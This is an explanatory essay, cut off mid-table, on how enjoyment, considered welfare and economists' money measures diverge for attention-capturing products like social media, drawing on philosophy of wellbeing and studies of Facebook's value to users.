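# Enjoyment and welfare as measures of what technology is worth, and why they diverge for products that capture attention

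## What is the difference between enjoying a product and being better off for it?

A product can be worth something to its user because the user enjoys it or because it makes the user's life go better. With a winter coat or a good mattress, the two go together so closely that nobody needs to separate them. But people can enjoy cigarettes, or social media that companies tune to keep them looking, without being better off. Philosophers have argued about how pleasure relates to a good life since Plato, and economists have changed their minds more than once about whether a good's value to a consumer is something the consumer feels or something the consumer's choices show. The answer matters for policy because a government that restricts a product has to form some view of what its users stand to lose.

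### One evening, scored four ways

In this invented example, Ruth gets home at eight in the evening and a friend texts to suggest a walk, but she stays on the sofa and scrolls through a video feed for 90 minutes. She rates how she feels every few minutes on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. Her ratings average 6 while she scrolls, and would have averaged 7 on the walk. The feed also makes her sleep badly, and her ratings average 4 from eight to noon the next day. After the walk, she would have slept properly and averaged 6 that morning. A week later, when she is rested, Ruth wishes she had not spent the evening scrolling.

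Judged by Ruth's choice, scrolling ranks first, since she was free to do either and chose to scroll. Her momentary enjoyment, or how good the experience felt while it was happening, was mildly positive. She liked the videos, and if asked at nine o'clock whether she was having a nice time, she could truthfully have said yes.

Total enjoyment over time is the sum of momentary enjoyment across every period a choice affects, including periods after use ends. Each period contributes its points above or below neutral multiplied by its length in hours. The scrolling contributes 1 × 1.5 = +1.5 and the tired morning −1 × 4 = −4, for a total of −2.5. The walk would have contributed 2 × 1.5 = +3 and the morning after it 1 × 4 = +4, for a total of +7.

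Considered welfare is how well a person's life goes overall, as judged by informed reflection or by a theory of what is good for people. It also counts against the scrolling, but for a reason the sum doesn't include. A week later, Ruth is bothered that she has now turned the same friend down three times. Even if she had slept perfectly well after the feed, and the scrolling had scored +5.5 in total, she would still wish she had gone.

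| Measure | Scrolling | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | taken | passed over |
| Momentary enjoyment (average rating over the 90 minutes) | 6, mildly pleasant | 7 |
| Total enjoyment over time (evening and next morning) | −2.5 | +7 |
| Considered welfare (Ruth's view a week later) | "I wish I had not" | what she wishes she had done |

The arithmetic assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, so that going from 4 to 5 is as much of a gain as going from 6 to 7. It also needs a neutral point, which determines whether the evening did Ruth any good at all. The choice of neutral point doesn't affect which evening was better, because both cover the same five and a half hours. Anyone who puts a value on a product also has to say what the user would have done without it, because the feed, at 6, is better than sitting around in neutral boredom but worse than the walk.

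### Moment and life, feeling and judgement

People who contrast "mere enjoyment" with "real wellbeing" often conflate two distinctions, one between the moment and the whole life and the other between feeling and judgement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that we can ask how well things are going for someone at a particular time or across a life, and that a life can be good overall even if parts of it went badly. We can make this distinction using only pleasure and pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic method for counting them over the longer term. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham (1789) valued a single pleasure by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, he also considered fecundity, the chance that more sensations of the same kind will follow, and purity, the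 chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. His procedure is to add up all the pleasures an act produces, both at first and later, do the same for the pains, and take the balance.

In Bentham's terms, Ruth's pleasure in the feed was impure, because a bad morning followed it. The walk would have been fecund, because it would have led to a better morning and perhaps another walk. A hedonist holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it, and can consistently condemn a pleasant habit by counting the pleasures and pains that follow it.

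A hedonist's answer can depend on how they weigh pleasures over time. Bentham's list includes nearness, so a pleasure now weighs more than the same pleasure later. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, gave every moment the same weight. They point out that discounting the future favours acts with immediate benefits and long-term harms, "a category that includes many self-destructive practices". The difference is trivial for one night's sleep, but it could reverse the answer for a smoker whose illness may come thirty years later. Some philosophers would deny that the sum is all that matters. They think a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when both contain the same amount of good.

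People's judgement of their lives can differ from the sum of their feelings, even if every feeling is counted. In *Back to Kahneman*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Read (2024) illustrates this with the painter Vincent van Gogh, or at least the van Gogh of legend. Read suggests that if someone had measured van Gogh's pleasure and pain throughout his life, the result might well have been worse than for people whose lives were unremarkable. Van Gogh might still have preferred his own life. If he did, he was judging it by something other than how it felt, rather than adding up his feelings incorrectly.

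People can also judge an experience while they are enjoying it. At a quarter past nine, Ruth may laugh at a video and think that it is a waste of an evening. She still enjoys the video, even though she judges the time badly spent.

Subjective well-being, the most common term in the research literature, means people's own reports of their feelings or of how satisfied they are with their lives. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Steps Toward a Science of Well-Being*, the standard definition combines high life satisfaction, the presence of positive feeling and the absence of negative feeling, but most research concentrates on life satisfaction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the lead author of *Back to Bentham?*, came to insist on separating feeling from satisfaction. According to Quartz's *Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy*,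 he describes happiness as a fleeting experience, while satisfaction builds up over time as people reach their goals and make a life they admire. A report that a product "lowers well-being" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether participants were asked about their feelings, their life satisfaction or both.

Regret is evidence about considered welfare, but it can be less accurate than the enjoyment felt at the time. Read retells Kahneman's anecdote of someone who listened to a beautiful recording of a symphony that ended with a terrible screech, and who said the noise had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined the memory. Most of the listening had been as good as it seemed at the time. Ruth's regret could be a similar mistake if she formed it on the tired morning, which is why she rests for a week first in the example.

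### Three versions of considered welfare

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts this with instrumental goods such as wealth, which are valuable only as a means to something else. Products are also instrumental goods, so a feed on someone's phone can improve their life only through what it brings them. Theories of wellbeing usually fall into three families: hedonism, desire theories (a life goes well when the person gets what they want) and objective list theories (certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them).

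Hedonists equate welfare with total enjoyment over time, so on their view a product that is enjoyable in the moment can leave someone worse off only if it lowers their total enjoyment. Anyone who rejects hedonism needs another account of what people are judging when they reflect on whether a product made them better off, and three such accounts are in common use.

One standard for being better off is informed preference, meaning what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. In the strict form described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best life for someone is the one they would desire if they knew all the non-evaluative facts. They would know what each option would be like and what would follow from it, but nobody would tell them which was better. This can differ a good deal from what people choose. The encyclopedia's example is a man who began training as a monk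 at the earliest possible age. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but stays because he has no conception of either life. His choice is free, but it is weak evidence of which life would suit him best. A user who can hardly remember an evening without a phone may be in a similar but milder position.

Another is satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which the philosopher L. W. Sumner made the basis of a theory of welfare in 1996. People judge their own lives, and a survey can ask them directly. One evening on the sofa will barely change the answer, though two hundred might. Satisfaction can differ from informed preference. Ruth might be content with a life of evening scrolling because she has never compared it with anything else, and she might want something different if she did.

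The remaining version appeals to objective goods, typically friendship and knowledge. On this view, the walk would have been good for Ruth in one way even if she had found it dull, because it would have kept up a friendship. The feed could also have been good for her if it taught her something true about her local election, because that is knowledge. A common complaint is that lists of objective goods are elitist, since they may include things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. The encyclopedia's answer is that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself justify interfering in their lives, and that someone could hold a very demanding view of the good life and still oppose all paternalism.

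### The economists' terms

Economists want quantities they can compare across people and products, and most of their vocabulary begins from choices.

Experienced utility, a term they share with psychologists, is value understood as felt experience. Ruth's ratings of 6 and 4 measure it. Decision utility is the weight an option carries in a person's choice, inferred from what the person chooses. At eight o'clock, the feed had more decision utility for Ruth than the walk did. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters. The left one gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he is indifferent between them and uses either. The toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility.

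Revealed preference is the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. If a shopper takes apples when pears cost the same, an economist infers that the shopper prefers apples. That inference is hard to dispute for fruit, but it is less secure when someone picks up a phone out of habit.

Two further terms describe a person's choices in money. Willingness to pay, or WTP, is the most a person would pay to obtain or keep something. A listener who would pay up to $6 a month for a music app has a WTP of $6. Willingness to accept, or WTA, is the least a person would take to give something up. If the same listener would delete the app for $10 a month but not for $9, the WTA is $10. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) reports asking one group of Facebook users for the most they would pay per month if they had to pay for it, and another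 group for the smallest monthly payment that would make it worth their while to stop using it. Standard theory predicts the same answer to both questions, but in many experiments with ordinary goods, WTA is about twice WTP.

Consumer surplus is what a good is worth to its buyers, in money, minus what they pay for it. Someone who would have paid $20 for a cinema ticket and gets it for $12 has a surplus of $8. When a service is free, everything it is worth to its users is surplus, which is why economists use the measure for social media. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) observe in *How much is social media worth?* that users pay Facebook nothing, so the service contributes nothing directly to gross domestic product, however much people value it. Because their participants already had Facebook for free, it made little sense to ask what they would pay for access. Instead, the researchers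 ran auctions in which people bid the amount they would need to be paid to give it up, and then paid the winners to deactivate their accounts.

All of these money measures are based on decisions, real or hypothetical, which is why Kahneman and colleagues class willingness to pay as an indirect measure of decision utility. If Ruth would have asked for $10 at eight o'clock to put the phone down, the $10 measures how much she wanted the feed then. It accounts for the next morning only if she was thinking about the next morning when she named the amount.

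### How "utility" changed its meaning

The word "utility" originally referred to feeling. The encyclopedia entry *Utility* quotes the Italian economist Ferdinando Galiani, who in 1750 defined it as "the capacity of a thing to procure us felicity", and Bentham used it for whatever in an object tends to produce benefit. On Read's account, Bentham treated choices as a direct measure of pleasure, and proposed that if a man would as soon have a sum of money as some other pleasure, the two should count as equal. He did not need separate terms for experienced and decision utility because he did not expect them to differ.

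William Stanley Jevons, Francis Edgeworth and the other economists who founded modern consumer theory in the 1870s and 1880s kept the felt sense of utility. If one basket of goods gave a consumer 20 units of utility and another gave 25, those numbers were amounts of pleasure. In 1881 Edgeworth imagined an ideal instrument that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would give the quantity of happiness over any period. The sum for Ruth's evening and morning is a crude version of his idea.

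Hands (2007) sets out the standard account of what happened next in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*. By the early twentieth century, introspection no longer counted as scientific observation, and a theory of demand based on pleasure looked vulnerable. Vilfredo Pareto, and later John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen in 1934, replaced amounts of utility with rankings of baskets of goods. Any numbers that preserve a consumer's ranking work equally well, so the numbers no longer measure how much the consumer feels. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to remove the remaining psychology by building the theory on observed choices alone, which was the origin of revealed preference. Hands disputes the standard account. He argues that economists never objected to psychology as such, only to the kind available at the time.

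Economists gained a good deal from the change, because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas anyone can observe a purchase, and money supplies a common scale. But they lost information about how people feel. A ranking that puts Ruth's feed above the walk doesn't show how either would have felt to her.

*Back to Bentham?* tried to recover the older sense of utility as felt experience. Economists had argued that felt experience can't be measured, and that measuring it is unnecessary because rational people will choose whatever gives them the best experience. Kahneman and colleagues answered the first argument by saying that people's reports of pleasure and pain vary with the stimulus in as orderly a way as their reports of loudness do. They answered the second by citing experiments in which people chose to repeat the more painful of two episodes. They limited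 their method to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already picked out felt experience as a relevant standard, and they did not think that covered every human outcome.

Read doubts that the method covers many cases. In his example of a party, the pleasure begins with the invitation, continues through the evening, dips with the hangover and returns as a fond memory that never quite fades. Meanwhile, other things in the person's life also raise and lower the ratings. Capturing what the party contributed would require measuring indefinitely, and he concludes that the method may be reliable only for a whole life, with instruments that do not yet exist. This seems too strict for practical purposes, since leaving out a faint memory causes only a small error, but it is a fair warning about any study that measures how people feel for only a month.

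Kahneman, who did the most to bring feeling back into economics, also changed his view. In the Economics Observatory's *Wellbeing policy*, a colleague recalls that he eventually decided life satisfaction, a form of judgement, was the best measure because memory plays such an important part in people's lives.

### Engagement

Engagement is a separate quantity that measures recorded use of a product, such as clicks, comments and time spent. In Ruth's case it is 90 minutes plus her taps. Suppose she had continued for another hour while her ratings sank to 4. Her engagement would have risen from 90 minutes to 150, but her enjoyment of the evening, calculated as before, would have fallen from +1.5 to +0.5. This doesn't count any further damage to the morning.

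Time spent is a partial guide to what a product is worth to its users. Corrigan and colleagues take Facebook's popularity as evidence in itself that users value it, and it would be odd if people spent hours a week on something that gave them nothing. Sunstein, however, proposes a category he calls "Wasting Time Goods", which people willingly use, perhaps from habit or something like addiction, but consider worthless on reflection. He conjectures that such goods explain why so many users say they would pay little or nothing for social media. He also allows that some wasted time is a way to relax and recharge, which people do not regret and might well pay for. A company's usage log would look the same whether ninety minutes on a feed was a welcome rest or a wasted evening.

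## Can an activity be enjoyable and still make a life go worse?

Nobody disputes that a pleasant activity can make a life worse by causing enough misery afterwards, as Ruth's scrolling did. Philosophers disagree about pleasant activities that have no unpleasant consequences. A hedonist thinks such an activity can leave someone worse off only if it replaces something they would have enjoyed more. Other philosophers think a person could enjoy themselves for decades and still have a poor life.

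### The case for hedonism, and Mill's amendment

Sumner (1992) treats Bentham, James Mill, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick as holding essentially the same hedonistic theory of welfare. Part of the theory's appeal is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person without changing how their life feels. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, calls this the experience requirement and thinks it is the right motivation for hedonism. But the requirement doesn't establish hedonism, because experiences might be good for people for reasons other than their pleasantness. For example, finally understanding a piece of mathematics might be better for someone than a warm bath, even if it feels no nicer.

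Another argument for hedonism starts from the question of why good things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* presents it as an exercise in which we list everything that seems good and ask what makes each item good. The answer for friendship or achievement may well be the pleasure it brings, but there seems to be nothing further to say about why pleasure itself is good. Sidgwick argued similarly that people praise knowledge, beauty and virtue roughly in proportion to the happiness these produce. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a related test, which is to imagine someone who has knowledge but neither enjoys it nor wants it to continue. Many people would say that such knowledge does the person no good, and hedonists conclude that knowledge benefits people only through the enjoyment it brings.

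That conclusion doesn't follow. As Parfit points out, it assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. A guitar can't make music without strings, but that doesn't mean the strings make the music on their own. Knowledge and enjoyment might likewise be worth a great deal together but little separately.

The classic objection to Bentham is that his view lets enough faint pleasure outweigh a fulfilling human life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a soul waiting to be born can choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. On the scale used for Ruth's evening, a human life that averaged 2 points above neutral would total 160 point-years, and an oyster that averaged a thousandth of a point above neutral would overtake it after 160,000 years.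 Kraut (2024) names the oyster after the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted this result. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

John Stuart Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration, so the pleasure of reading Shakespeare can be worth more than any amount of animal pleasure. To find out which of two pleasures is higher, he proposed asking people who have experienced both. Critics have long objected that if something other than intensity and duration makes a pleasure better, then something other than pleasantness must be good, and Mill has given up hedonism. His test is also awkward to apply to products. Ruth knows both walks and video feeds, and she chose the feed. Mill explained such choices by saying that people lose the capacity for more demanding pleasures when they lack the time or opportunity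 for them. He may have been right, but the same explanation would let him dismiss any judge who disagreed.

The oyster's life contains more total pleasure only because it lasts longer. Scrolling a feed doesn't add hours to Ruth's day, so if the walk would have been more pleasant, a hedonist can object to her scrolling without relying on Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures.

### The experience machine

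Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked readers to imagine a device that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, while it seemed to them that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. They would not know that they were in the tank, and everyone they cared about could plug in too. In outline, the argument runs:

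1. If only the felt quality of experience matters to how well a life goes, then a sufficiently pleasant life on the machine would be better for a person than an ordinary life.
2. Most people judge that it would not be better, and would refuse to plug in.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that something besides felt experience matters to how well a life goes.
4. So hedonism is probably false.

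The conclusion is only probable because people can value something that isn't valuable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains. Nozick thought people want to do certain things, be a certain sort of person, and have contact with a reality that nobody made for them. He was asking about a whole life, and in 1989 he added that the machine's pleasures might be "quite acceptable in limited doses", so his argument doesn't condemn an evening of escapism.

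The main reply is that people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by telling participants that they were already on the machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% of those who learned nothing about their real lives chose to go back to reality. So did 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, but only 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard attributed the pattern to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are.

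The prison figure is sometimes quoted without mentioning the prison, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which makes the reversal look far more dramatic than it was. Almost anyone, hedonist or not, would prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. De Brigard also never tested the original case on his participants. Weijers (2013) did, with a different group of students, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 66 out of 79 (84%) chose reality. The fairest comparison is therefore between that 84% and the figure of about half from De Brigard's study, though the samples differed and De Brigard's were small (the prison group had 24 people).

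A fall of that size suggests that attachment to the status quo makes people refuse the machine more often than they otherwise would. But if people cared only about pleasure and staying put, nearly everyone already on a pleasant machine should have stayed. About half left, though some of them may have hoped that reality would be nicer. To address this, Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life on a machine and had enjoyed that half much more. Only 55% thought he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience counts.

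Other philosophers compare two lives without asking anyone to leave one for the other. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one in touch with reality and the other not. In a similar example from Shelly Kagan, a businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life is worse than that of a man who has the same feelings and is right about their causes. Status quo bias can't explain this. Hedonists reply that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism would pick the real life, since they would lose no pleasure by doing so. That explains why someone would choose the real life, but it explains less well why people judge the deceived man to have been unlucky.

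Lin concludes that the experience machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't refute it, which seems about right. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still holds that bias and risk aversion may explain people's reluctance to plug in. For consumer products, the argument applies to fewer cases than its fame suggests, since a video of a real dog on a skateboard, for example, deceives nobody. When a user is delighted by 400 admiring comments and doesn't know that a marketing firm paid for them, the argument does apply, and a hedonist has to count that delight in full.

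### A craving that is always satisfied

Desire theorists have a simple explanation for why people refuse the machine. People want to write a novel, and on the machine they would only seem to write one. If a life goes well when someone gets what they want, the obvious way to assess it is to add up their satisfied desires and subtract the unsatisfied ones, giving more weight to stronger desires. Parfit calls theories of this kind summative, and he devised a hypothetical case against them.

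He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, though it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and neither the injection nor its after-effects will feel good or bad. Otherwise you will live as you do now. You would rather not become an addict, and if you do, you will always regret it, but only mildly, because the main inconvenience is having to carry the supplies.

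Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 9, and your standing wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 3 each day. A summative theory subtracts the frustrated wish from the satisfied craving, which leaves a net gain of 6 a day, or 2,190 a year. The theory therefore implies that Parfit has done you a great favour by addicting you, which is hard to believe. Since the drug brings no pleasure, the case also shows that satisfying a strong desire can be worth nothing to the person who has it.

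Parfit shows that ignoring any desire a person would prefer not to have does not repair the theory. Someone in agony intensely wants it to end, and would much prefer not to have that desire. If that desire didn't count, agony could not be bad for them on the repaired theory.

He suggests asking about larger stretches of life. A local desire is for something particular, such as this morning's injection. A global preference is about part of one's life considered as a whole, or all of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction whether or not you became an addict, and you have already taken the daily cravings into account when you form that preference. On a global theory, the drug therefore harms you a little. Engagement figures are closer to the summative theory, because each return to an app adds another satisfied impulse to the total, and the figures don't measure whether the user wants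 a life with so many of those impulses.

In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from wanting to have, or to act on, a particular want. The unwilling addict, as described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, wants to take the drug, wants not to take it, and wants her desire to abstain to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt called this last attitude a second-order volition. A "wanton" addict has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one she acts on. Someone who deletes an app at midnight and reinstalls it at breakfast may well be an unwilling addict in this sense.

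Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will, not welfare. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, the unwilling addict lacks free will because the desire she acts on is not the one she wants to act on. A drug addict's life probably goes better when her second-order volition wins. But a desire about one's desires can rest on a mistake, like any other desire. A man brought up to think all idleness sinful might wish he didn't want to watch cartoons, and he might be better off if he dropped the wish and kept watching.

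### What a fully informed adviser would want

The informed-preference standard is meant to correct such mistakes. Sidgwick's early definition required a person to foresee what would follow from every option and to imagine it adequately. Parfit remarks that people who quote this definition seldom notice that Sidgwick went on to reject it. Sidgwick thought a person could know everything and still want something irrational, so he added that the person's desires must be in harmony with reason. He could define a person's good in terms of desire and still be a hedonist because he thought pleasure was what a reasonable person would ultimately want for themselves.

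Twentieth-century writers tried to do without the appeal to reason. Richard Brandt counted only the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's actual preferences from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want you to want in your actual position. He treated the informed self as an adviser because its own needs differ from yours. Someone who already knows how every film ends may not want to watch any of them, but that gives you no reason to avoid films.

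Norlin (1995) reviews Connie Rosati's two lines of argument against these theories. One starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Learning what it is like to live every possible life would transform anyone, so the transformed adviser might no longer care about the same things, and the original person might have no reason to listen to the adviser.

Rosati and David Sobel also doubted that a single fully informed viewpoint could exist. An adviser could know what an evening without a phone was like in 1975 only by experiencing it as someone who had never owned a mobile phone and didn't miss one, and could know what giving up a phone is like now only by missing it. Nobody can be in both states at once. Sobel considered an adviser who lives one life after another, forgets each before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. But remembering a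 life in which you had never owned a phone is different from living it, and the order of the memories could affect the adviser's verdict.

These objections seriously weaken the idea of ranking every life a person might lead, but they are less of a problem for comparing two ways of spending an evening. Someone who has spent a year with a feed and a year without it can remember both reasonably well, and is far better placed to judge than someone who has tried only one. This narrower approach treats better-informed preferences as better evidence of what is good for people, not as the definition of it.

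Knowledge might also fail to improve what people want. John Rawls imagined a man whose chosen life is counting blades of grass. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the grass-counter is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options. If she is well informed and not neurotic, an informed-preference theorist has to say that counting grass is the best life for her. Some philosophers accept that, and others take it as proof that the theory leaves something out.

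### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

Objective-list theorists think the grass-counter is missing things that are good for her whether or not she wants them. Parfit's examples include developing one's abilities, knowledge, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived and being manipulated, so deceiving or manipulating users would count against a product even if they enjoyed every minute. Some list theorists, following Aristotle, say the items on the list are good because they perfect human nature, while others think no common explanation is needed. All of them rely on reflective judgement to decide what goes on the list, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hedonists and desire theorists have to rely on it too.

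A blunter reply to the charge of elitism is that a theory can be elitist and still be true. The charge of alienation is harder to answer. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. For example, a season ticket to the opera does not benefit a man who hears only shouting, however beautiful the singing is.

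Hybrid theorists accommodate this by requiring both an objective good and some enjoyment of it or desire for it. Parfit ends his essay with a view of this kind, though he doesn't commit to it. On that view, it is good for someone to have knowledge or mutual love, for example, while strongly wanting them. Pleasure in worthless objects has no value, and neither does knowledge without any pleasure in it. Ruth's walk would then have done her good only if she had been glad of the company.

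Hybrid theories have difficulty with adaptive preferences, which people form when they learn not to want what they can't have. Jon Elster named the problem after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied it to poverty and the position of women, arguing that people who have long been deprived often adjust their hopes and report being content. This is a problem for any theory that takes a person's attitudes at face value, because the contentment is real and the person gets what they want.

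Adaptation alone doesn't discredit a preference, though. People who lose the use of their legs often come to enjoy lives they once dreaded, and it would be insulting to tell them their enjoyment doesn't count. A more useful test is whether the preference would last if better options became available and the person had time to get used to them. A teenager may say he prefers his phone to going out when the youth club has closed and the last bus leaves at six. He may mean it, but we can learn little from his preference about how a phone compares with a youth club.

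### The contented heavy scroller

Most of these theories imply that something is wrong when someone scrolls heavily and hates it. Cases without regret are much harder to judge. Suppose that Owen, who is 40 and lives alone, has watched short videos for four hours every evening for ten years. He sleeps well and does his job. He rates his evenings at 6, a point above neutral, and is satisfied with his life. He doesn't wish he wanted anything else. Ten years ago he nearly joined a choir, where he would have made close friends and become a good singer.

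| Standard | Is Owen worse off than if he had joined the choir? |
|---|---|
| Total enjoyment over time | Only if he would have enjoyed the choir life more |
| Sum of satisfied desires | Probably not, since he satisfies dozens of small desires every evening |
| Second-order desires | No, since he is happy to want what he wants |
| Satisfaction with life | Not on his own report, though he has never known the alternative |
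| Global preference | Possibly, if he would have been much gladder of the choir life |
| Informed preference | Unknown, because he has tried only one of the two lives |
| Objective list | Yes, because he lacks close friendships and an ability he could have developed |
| Hybrid of list and enjoyment | Yes, provided he would have enjoyed the friendships and the singing |

For the hedonist, the answer depends entirely on what Owen would have done instead. Four hours a day is 1,460 hours a year, so the feed is worth +1,460 to him annually. If his evenings in the choir life had averaged 7, they would have been worth +2,920. If tedious rehearsals had lowered the average to 5.5, they would have been worth +730, and the feed would have been the better choice. Bramble's version of hedonism gives the feed less value, because it counts the diversity of a person's pleasures and holds that mere repetition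 adds nothing to a life. Owen's three-thousandth evening would then count for very little. This view may be too strong, since it implies the same about a daily cup of coffee that someone enjoys as much as ever.

The entry for global preference may seem odd, since Owen prefers the life he has. Parfit gives the example of choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He might be glad of his choice whichever he made. If being glad were enough to make the chosen evening better, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. So he also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strength. If he would be mildly glad of the party and very glad of *King Lear*, then *King Lear* gives him the better evening. Owen is mildly glad of his evenings. If he would have been very glad of the choir, it would have given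 him a better life, even though he has never regretted his evenings. So a survey that finds no regret among heavy users doesn't show that they are as well off as they could have been.

Suppose Owen now spends a year in the choir. He makes friends, learns to sing and comes to know that life well, but he enjoys it less than the feed and goes back to his videos. Hedonists and informed-preference theorists would say he is right to go back. An objective-list theorist would still think he had given up something good for him. On Parfit's hybrid view, neither life offers him much, because he takes little pleasure in the friendships and the videos he enjoys have little value.

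## What do the prices people put on social media measure?

Owen pays nothing for his videos, so we can't tell from his spending what they are worth to him. Economists estimate the value of free products by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving them up. For social media the answers are large, and some economists treat them as a measure of how much it improves people's lives. But people also say they would pay almost nothing to use it, and many students would pay to have it shut down for everyone at their university.

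### Paying people to go without

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, developed the method for large populations. In 2016 and 2017, they recruited representative samples of US Facebook users and made each person a single offer, from $1 to $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. The median willingness to accept, which is the offer that half of users would take, was about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. The margins of error overlap widely, so the fall may be due to chance.

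The researchers picked one respondent in every 200 and carried out that person's choice. They paid at the end of the month, after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. This gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $40 to a user called Maya. She gains $10 if she accepts an offer of $50 and loses $10 if she accepts one of $30. Her answer can't change the size of the offer, so she has nothing to gain by bargaining.

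Another design gets an exact figure from each person. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which dates from 1964, Maya names the least she would take to give up Facebook, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her minimum, she gives up Facebook and receives the full offer. Otherwise she keeps Facebook and gets nothing. Suppose Facebook is worth $40 to her. If she asks for $80 and the computer draws $65, she misses a deal that would have left her $25 better off. If she asks for $20 and the computer draws $30, she gives up something worth $40 for $30. She avoids both mistakes by asking for $40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried both designs for Facebook and found no statistically significant difference.

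The answers vary in sensible ways. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money to leave, and people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less. The researchers then tested other services on students in a European laboratory, again with real payments. The median student wanted €536 to go without WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for phone maps, €6.79 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter. In interviews afterwards, students explained the WhatsApp figure by saying they relied on it to arrange things with family, friends and classmates. Going without WhatsApp is hard partly because everyone else is still using it, so part of the €536 is compensation for being cut off from them.

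Later work has extended the method to more countries and products. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *GDP-B*, reports a study of about 40,000 people in 13 countries, run in partnership with Facebook's owner, Meta. The median value of a month of Facebook was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. While 19% of people would have given it up for less than $5, 27% wanted more than $100. He also makes a preliminary estimate that 24 categories of digital service together give each person in the United States a surplus of about $900 a month, or around 18% of average income. GDP-B is a proposed companion to gross domestic product that would count such benefits. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, calculated that including Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth.

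The US survey also covered cigarettes. Their median value was among the lowest of any product because most people don't smoke, but their mean value was high because smokers wanted a lot of money to give them up. An addict would also want a lot of money each morning to give up Parfit's imaginary drug, although it gives no pleasure and the addict would rather be free of it. Willingness to accept measures how much people want to avoid losing something, and both craving and enjoyment raise it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures can miss harm to other people, damage to health that users don't fully appreciate, and lock-in.

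### Five dollars to use it, ninety-nine to stop

If these figures measured what social media is worth to its users, people should be willing to pay similar amounts to keep it. But in Sunstein's April 2018 pilot survey of 439 Facebook users, the median amount people would pay to use Facebook (WTP) was $1 a month, while the median amount they would demand to give it up (WTA) was $59. Of those asked what they would pay, 46% said $0. He then asked a nationally representative sample of Americans the same questions about nine platforms. Both surveys were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay or give up a platform.

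| Group | Median WTP, per month | Median WTA, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users, pilot survey | $1 | $59 |
| Facebook users, larger survey | $5 | $99 |
| People who don't use Facebook, larger survey | $5 | – |
| YouTube users | $5 | $88 |
| LinkedIn users | $8 | $99 |
| WhatsApp users | $10 | $100 |

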